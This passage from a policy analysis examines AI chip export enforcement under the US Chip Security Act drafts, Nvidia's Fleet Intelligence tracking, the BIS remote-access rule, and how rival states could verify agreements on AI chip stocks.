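The May 2025 bill required companies to report chips only when they obtained "credible information" that the chips had gone, which a company that never looked might never obtain. The March version removed this incentive not to look by making a failed check reportable in itself. Companies would first have had a reasonable time to verify or repair the mechanism, which would filter out many of the false alarms from faults and network problems. But the June text lets Commerce leave out the duty to report. Without it, a company could run checks, find that 500 chips had stopped responding, and not tell BIS until asked.

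Commerce could also keep a record of each covered chip's location and current user, in effect a chip registry, but no version requires it to. Rehman wants the record to be compulsory. The June text strengthens the optional power by letting Commerce demand information from anyone involved in a chip's design, sale, distribution or physical security. The May 2025 bill required information only from companies holding a licence or other authorisation. The wider power could help Commerce follow a chip through several resellers, but Commerce would still have to enforce its demands against firms abroad.

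The limits on disabling chips also came later. The May 2025 bill required Commerce to study ways to modify the functions of illegally acquired chips. The July draft added a clause that nothing directs Commerce to require a mechanism that could hinder a chip, such as a kill switch or geofencing, which restricts where a chip works. That clause is still in the June text and would also cover expiring operating licences. It does not ban such features, and another clause preserves Commerce's other enforcement powers. The June text also does not direct Commerce to require location checks that need physical changes to a chip's hardware, so any required checks would probably be limited to what existing chips can do.

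The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the committee's version of the bill would add work for ten full-time BIS employees, at a total cost of $12 million by 2031. They would write rules, process licence applications, look for unlicensed exporters and prepare reports. The estimate does not mention reviewing failed checks. If a million chips generated 120,000 queries a year, as in the budget above, each of the ten employees would have 12,000 to handle on top of their other work.

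### Nvidia's measures of 30 November

Nvidia's measures can start sooner because they need no rulemaking. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that some overseas neoclouds (cloud providers specialising in AI computing) will have to use the Fleet Intelligence software. TecnoAndroid adds that Nvidia gave no start date for this requirement. Nvidia will also check customers' sites after delivery to see whether the chips are still in their authorised locations. The software already covers more than 100,000 GPUs, but none of the reports gives the number outside the United States.

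Earlier in November, Nvidia had made the software a condition for cloud companies in Southeast Asia that want to become official partners, which gives them preferred access to its chips, according to Tom's Hardware. Elsewhere the software remained voluntary, and Nvidia did not automatically receive location data from every customer. The new requirement is wider but still applies only to neoclouds. A company that buys servers for its own use can avoid it, as can a reseller that never switches the chips on. In the Super Micro case, Company-1 allegedly ordered servers as if for its own use, so it might not have had to install the software.

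Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, called the original version unlikely to be a serious defence against smuggling because operators could decline to take part. The November requirement partly addresses this objection, since Nvidia can refuse to sell to a neocloud that declines. But TechRadar notes that Nvidia has not disclosed how it will enforce the requirement or what penalty a customer would face.

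BIS would carry out the official audits, using the software's data on which chips a customer has and where they are. Nvidia would do the site checks after delivery itself, which gives it a conflict of interest, because if it found a diversion it could lose a customer and expose its own sales to investigation. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, defended the company's dealings with Megaspeed by saying that it had "counted every one" of the chips there. Bloomberg's figures leave about 50,000 of Megaspeed's chips unaccounted for. Whichever is right, an outside auditor's count would be more credible than Nvidia's.

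The June text of the Chip Security Act does not say who must carry out the periodic audits, so it would not prevent Commerce from accepting Nvidia's site checks as audits. Commerce could fix this by requiring an auditor that neither the seller nor the operator chooses.

### Objections to compulsory checks

Nvidia and other companies in an industry group argued first that chip tracking was untested and possibly infeasible, Eastland reports. Nvidia has since undermined the claim of infeasibility by announcing Fleet Intelligence, which it promotes as a way to track processors for government audits. The claim that tracking is untested still has some force, because the published trials did not involve an operator trying to cheat and Nvidia has not published a location error in kilometres. Neither point is a strong reason to reject the bill, because Commerce could require site audits wherever delay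 checks proved unreliable.

The security objection is harder to dismiss. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* criticises an earlier version of the bill that would have required location mechanisms in the chips and systems. The June text would require Commerce to study whether stronger mechanisms introduce new vulnerabilities, and would not direct it to require any mechanism that would "meaningfully undermine" a product's cybersecurity. The July 2025 draft lacked the word "meaningfully", so the later text allows some added risk.

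The risk depends on the mechanism. A site audit adds no code to a chip. According to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform*, Nvidia's monitoring program only reads data and does not change the host computer's configuration. A flaw in it should therefore do less damage than a flaw in software that can switch chips off. Compulsory firmware would be riskier, because an error could affect every chip running it.

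Some foreign buyers might switch to other suppliers rather than accept checks. The June text would have Commerce assess foreign competitors' chips every year and would let it waive the requirements if it found that the checks placed an undue burden on US competitiveness and were inconsistent with national security. Commerce would also have to show that its other export powers had not dealt with competition from foreign chips free of such checks, and give Congress 30 days' notice with a detailed quantitative analysis. These conditions would make a waiver difficult to justify, which protects the checks but may not reassure sellers.

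The bill's supporters also expect checks to help some sales. Commerce would have to tell Congress whether it could relax controls on particular countries for chips with a security mechanism. Commerce would only be making a recommendation, so an exporter would pay for the checks before knowing whether it would gain any new market.

Beijing has denounced all three export bills as attempts to weaponise trade and technology, The Korea Times reports, and Chinese regulators had already questioned Nvidia about possible back doors. According to Jacobs, Nvidia says that its monitoring software cannot disable a chip or alter its behaviour, and that customers install it themselves and can inspect its published source code. Customers can therefore check the software for a kill switch, but reading its code cannot rule out hidden functions in the chip's built-in firmware.

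Besides locating chips, the software collects data on power use, memory traffic and how busy each chip is. A competitor or government could use this data to learn when a company is running a large project. A delay check needs only the chip's identity and the timing of its reply, so BIS could limit compulsory reporting to those and leave the rest optional. Under the June text, Commerce's proposed rules would have to explain how the system can work in countries whose laws protect personal data or require data to stay within their borders.

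Some host governments also want more disclosure. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. If Malaysia shared these figures, inspectors could compare them with an operator's chip count.

Rehman makes the opposite complaint, that the checks are too weak. The bill lists "periodic" audits. As she acknowledges, these could include random visits, but the bill does not guarantee that, so an operator might still have time to prepare for each one. Commerce could solve most of this without amending the act by requiring some visits at short notice in the final rule.

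### Remote use and Commerce's new rule

Location checks do not identify a chip's customer, so a chip in Johor Bahru sends a landmark the same reply whether it serves a Malaysian bank or a Chinese AI company. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that companies built data centres in Southeast Asia and sold computing power to Chinese customers after BIS issued a rule in October 2023. The rule barred exports of advanced chips to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China or Macau, but did not say whether renting out a chip's computing power counted.

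The November 2026 rule makes the licence requirement explicit above 12 million TPP. According to National Law Review, a provider cannot stay below this limit by dividing the work among data centres that share resources or by selling through an intermediary. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that the rule applies when the computing power is used to train or supply AI models for restricted companies. There is an exception for commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops.

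Published summaries of the rule are less clear on how the limit applies to several customers. National Law Review and Katten describe computing power provided to "a company", while The Vanguard USA refers to "companies". If the limit applies to each company separately, a data centre could rent the equivalent of 700 H100s to each of ten unrelated Chinese customers without a licence. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and could clarify this.

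BIS relies on customer checks to enforce the rule. A supplier must ask whether a foreign data centre's customers have owners in restricted countries, and keep records of the answers. If the data centre cannot or will not say, the supplier must resolve that warning sign before shipping. The supplier must also tell buyers that they will need a licence if they later provide the restricted service. These duties give investigators records to examine, but the data centre still supplies most of the information, and a Chinese customer can hide behind a shell company.

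Location checks can narrow the search. An H100 counts for about 16,000 TPP, so a site with 600 of them has 9.6 million TPP and cannot exceed the limit on its own. BIS could use verified chip counts to find sites large enough to exceed it, then examine their customer accounts and links to other sites.

The rule's legal basis is uncertain. BIS now maintains that the 2023 wording always covered rented computing power, which would make years of past rentals unlawful. But according to WilmerHale, BIS had earlier advised that its regulations did not cover such services, and had supported a separate bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new authority. Nvidia says it will implement the rule and supports legislation to give the rule an explicit basis. The AI Overwatch Act, one of the other two bills in the defence package, could provide that basis if Congress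 passes it, because it contains provisions against remote access by Chinese AI companies.

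## Verifying transfers between states that distrust each other

BIS can set the terms for exporting US chips because a buyer that rejects those terms gets no chips. An agreement between rivals has to satisfy both sides. If the United States and China agreed to declare or limit their stocks of AI chips, each would have to prove its own compliance and check the other's. Each would want accurate reports from any devices on the other's chips, without having devices on its own chips reveal more than it had agreed to disclose.

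A state would also be a stronger opponent than a smuggler. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) assumes that a state might spend billions of dollars evading the checks. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, adds that a government could make the chip designer, the manufacturer and the data centre operator conspire on its behalf.

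Attestation loses much of its value when the states distrust each other. A US official can rely on Nvidia's root key to tell genuine chips from fakes. But Chinese officials would have to accept certificates from an American company, and US officials would have to accept them from Huawei, which designs AI chips in China. Either company could certify chips that do not exist if its government told it to.

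An agreement would also change the location check. To enforce export rules, a verifier has to show that a chip is outside China, and landmark servers in other countries are enough for that. Under an agreement, many chips would be in China lawfully, so the verifier would have to show that each was at its declared site. That requires a landmark server in or very near the same building, where the host controls physical access.

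### Devices that both sides can trust

Arms-control inspectors have long worked with equipment that one side supplies and the other side houses. Baker and colleagues propose similar precautions for devices in data centres. For a landmark that an American team wants to install beside Chinese chips, they would work like this:

1. **Joint design.** Both countries use the same device, with a published design that each has examined. It should be as simple as possible, because every extra function is a place to hide something. The Linux operating system has millions of lines of code, and researchers have found more than 1,000 security flaws in it in recent years. Some programs that isolate one task from another need only tens of thousands of lines.
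2. **Random teardown.** The host picks some of the delivered devices and takes them apart to check that they match the design.
3. **Two seals.** Each country puts its own seal on the case, so that neither can open it alone without leaving a trace.
4. **Limited data.** The device has no internet connection, and the host checks how much information leaves it. The supplier then can't collect secrets through it, or send a command that sabotages many devices at once.

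The teardown needs a larger sample than a search for missing chips, because losing one chip hardly matters, while one spying device might be all the supplier needs. If the host opens 100 of 1,000 devices, it has only a 10 per cent chance of finding a single doctored one. It is better to deliver two devices for each position and let the host choose which to open and which to install. The host then has a 50 per cent chance of finding a single doctored device, and a 99.9 per cent chance of finding at least one of ten.

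Opening samples for inspection is affordable for a simple device but not for an AI chip. To examine a chip fully, technicians strip off up to 100 layers and scan each one with an electron microscope, which destroys the chip. Opening 1 per cent of a million chips at $25,000 each would cost $250 million. States can therefore build trust in a separate device more easily than in the chip itself, although the device still depends on the chip's key to identify which chip has responded.

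The agreed data could be little more than a list of chip identifiers and a yes or no for each location. Some governments might object that the list would give an enemy a set of targets. Baker and colleagues reply that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. They consider records of what the chips compute far more sensitive.

### What the proposals say about readiness

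Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, each meant to detect violations largely independently of the others. Much of their paper concerns what chips compute, but an agreement that only capped each country's computing power would need only their check that nobody has a large undeclared group of chips.

| Layer | How it would deal with undeclared chips | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | The chip refuses to run work that breaks the rules | Serious unsolved security problems |
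| Taps on the network between chips | Paired with custody checks on samples of chips | Needs research, and new hardware for the strongest version |
| Sensors, such as power meters | Paired with sealed servers that refuse prohibited work | Needs research |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report hidden chips | Could start soonest |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistent answers expose hidden chips | Established method |
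| National intelligence | Spying, intercepted messages and hacking | Already in use |

Taps and sensors cannot find chips they aren't attached to, so they need to be combined with a custody check. A verifier would confirm the owner and location of randomly chosen chips at each stage from manufacture to destruction. Small users could be exempt.

Baker and colleagues give no dates. Scher and Thiergart made rough estimates in November 2024:

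| Measure | Time needed |
|---|---|
| Physical inspections | Technically possible at once |
| Registry of owners and locations | Less than a year |
| Secure processor fitted beside existing chips | One to two years to develop, and about a year to produce and install |
| Location features in new chips that could withstand a state | At least two years, and more than another year before such chips made up much of the stock |

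Avellar and Grunewald's estimate of about a year for delay checks is shorter because they were considering smugglers. The longer estimates also assume that someone does the work, but the known funding is small. Baker and colleagues list $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for tamper-protected devices of this kind, and $2 million to $10 million announced in 2025 for related hardware.

Harack, Trager and colleagues at the University of Oxford are more hopeful about transfers. *Verification for International AI Governance*, their report, rates an agreement to share AI chips as verifiable today, provided that the sending state can tolerate the risk of misuse. They do not expect five years of serious effort to change that rating, because the risk arises after the chips have arrived. They rate rules on what data centres compute as unverifiable today but verifiable after five years of such effort. That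 would require special hardware in the data centres and a separate data centre that both sides had checked and could use to process confidential evidence. Two states could perhaps also use the separate data centre to compare their chip registers without showing them to each other.

Harack and colleagues also assume that developers will be able to train large models across many small sites with little loss of efficiency. If so, developers could evade an agreement that covered only large data centres by training at small sites instead.

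### Chips that never enter the account

All these checks start from a list of chips. A chip can be missing from the list because a domestic factory made it in secret, a smuggler brought it in years ago, or its owner left it out of the first declaration.

Suppose a state declares one million chips but really has 1,050,000. In the first year it receives 200,000 new chips and retires 4,500, at the replacement rate from the University of Illinois:

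1,000,000 + 200,000 − 0 − 4,500 = 1,195,500 expected

Inspectors count 1,195,500 chips at the declared sites, which matches the state's books, but the state actually has 1,245,500. The hidden 50,000 are in neither the books nor the count, so the two will match every year, however carefully the inspectors work.

Cheating after the first declaration would struggle to catch up with that error:

| Source of hidden chips | Over five years |
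|---|---|
| Opening declaration too low by 5% | 50,000 |
| 1% of new chips diverted before anyone counts them | 10,000 |
| As many false retirements as real ones | 22,500 |

The later discrepancies total 32,500, and at 6,500 a year they would take almost eight years to reach 50,000. If the 50,000 hidden chips were H100s running at 40 per cent of peak speed, they would perform about 1.7 × 10²⁶ operations in 100 days, well over the reporting threshold in the revoked US executive order.

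An error of 5 per cent would be small by current standards. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them and attributed another 1.1 million to China as a whole. Koopmanschap and Barten, who use these figures in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), think researchers could trace many of the rest, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. Epoch has identified the sites of only about 15 per cent of the chips, though it looked only for large data centres.

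Satellites can find some of the sites where chips are hidden. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. In one test, an automated classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same kind of coolers as a hospital or a supermarket, so the 50,000 hidden chips could be spread across 50 ordinary-looking buildings. A 12-metre shipping container can hold 100 H100-equivalents. Koopmanschap and Barten say that if a state actively hides its chips, even single sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents cannot be ruled out.

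Whistleblowers, interviews and spies are more promising because they can work even if the chip is not on a list. Fifty secret sites need builders, electricians and technicians, any of whom might talk. But Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how well any of the three methods would work, because a government can choose a small, loyal staff and watch them closely.

China would have a reason not to declare smuggled chips, because declaring them would identify the companies that bought them and give US prosecutors evidence. An amnesty for every chip in the first declaration would remove that reason, but the US government would have to let the smugglers' customers keep their chips.

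### Counting at the factory

Factory records offer an independent check on the first declaration. Suppose a country's factories have made 600,000 AI chips, and the country has imported 500,000, exported none and scrapped 50,000. It should have 1,050,000. If it declares only 1,000,000, inspectors can immediately ask about the other 50,000.

The industry is concentrated enough to make this realistic. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 factories that make the most advanced AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten add that only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory these chips use, and only one, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the most advanced lithography machines. They consider a secret factory for frontier chips infeasible today because of its size and complexity.

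*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists inspections to confirm that a chip factory stays within a production limit or makes only authorised designs, and monitoring for new factories. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would start earlier in the supply chain, with an international register of critical chipmaking tools and components. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, would collect several years of sales records from chipmakers and distributors. It argues that even secret government projects probably bought their chips through traceable channels.

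Sales records identify only the first buyer, as the Super Micro case suggests. A worldwide balance might show that 600,000 chips are missing without showing which country has them.

A factory can also misreport its output. It makes many chips at once on a disc of silicon called a wafer, and some of them don't work. If the wafers carried a million chips and 60 per cent worked, the factory made 600,000 working chips. By reporting that only 55 per cent worked, it could hide 50,000 of them, and the discrepancy in the example would disappear. To detect this, inspectors would have to examine the rejects or compare the reported output with the number of parts delivered by another supplier. If each chip needs six stacks of memory and the assembly plant received 3.6 million stacks, it should have produced about 600,000 chips.

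That comparison works best when the state being checked doesn't control the suppliers. The three memory companies are South Korean and American, so their records could help the United States check a Chinese plant that buys from them, but would be of little help with one that uses Chinese memory. China would be relying on records from companies in the United States and South Korea, a US ally. Each side would probably insist on having its own inspectors at the other's factories.

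A government that found a discrepancy would still have to decide how to respond. BIS can stop supplies to a dishonest buyer, but neither government can stop deliveries from the other's factories. Baker and colleagues suggest first raising questions through a standing commission, then opening a focused investigation, then making more intrusive checks and, in an emergency, demanding that the suspect data centres be switched off. After that, the options are sanctions, leaving the agreement, or force.

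### Export enforcement as a trial run

Avellar and Grunewald argue that enforcing export controls is a chance to test methods that a later international agreement could use. Missile verification is a precedent for building the tools first. According to Harack and colleagues, new verification methods late in the Cold War widened the range of possible deals and eventually enabled the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles.

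Enforcement would also make the first declaration more accurate. Chips registered now won't have to be searched for later, and diverted chips are hard to trace or recover. Less smuggling would also leave fewer countries with large stocks, so fewer governments would have to join.

The two rivals may want some of the same information. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that all major powers have an interest in keeping AI chips from terrorists and small pariah states, as they did with uranium. A first agreement could be limited to exchanging the serial numbers of missing chips.

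But export enforcement would leave the hardest parts untested. It looks for exported chips that have been diverted, and doesn't cover chips that a state makes itself or chooses not to declare. It also wouldn't test whether two governments can trust the same device, since only one of them chooses the device.

A one-sided scheme could also make an agreement harder to reach. Under the US plans, an American company's software and keys would help American officials keep chips away from China. Chinese regulators already suspect back doors in Nvidia's chips, and hidden trackers in server shipments give them more reason for suspicion. If Chinese companies came to see every location feature as a US tool against China, they would have more reason to buy domestic chips, which no US registry covers. The undeclared stock would then be harder to estimate.

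There is little evidence for this effect. China and the United States distrusted each other long before anyone proposed chip tracking, and Washington and Moscow verified arms agreements while aiming missiles at each other. In 1998, China agreed to limited American visits to imported computers after first refusing them. A one-sided scheme seems more likely to make an agreement harder to reach than to rule it out.

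The design of the scheme affects how willing China would be to accept it. Baker and colleagues urge caution with any mechanism that can disable chips as well as check them, and suggest that several parties should have to approve its use. A location check with a published design and no power to switch anything off would meet most of BIS's needs, and Chinese engineers could examine it before their government decided whether to accept it. A remote lock under American control would deter smugglers more, but it is the feature Beijing would be least likely to allow in its data centres.
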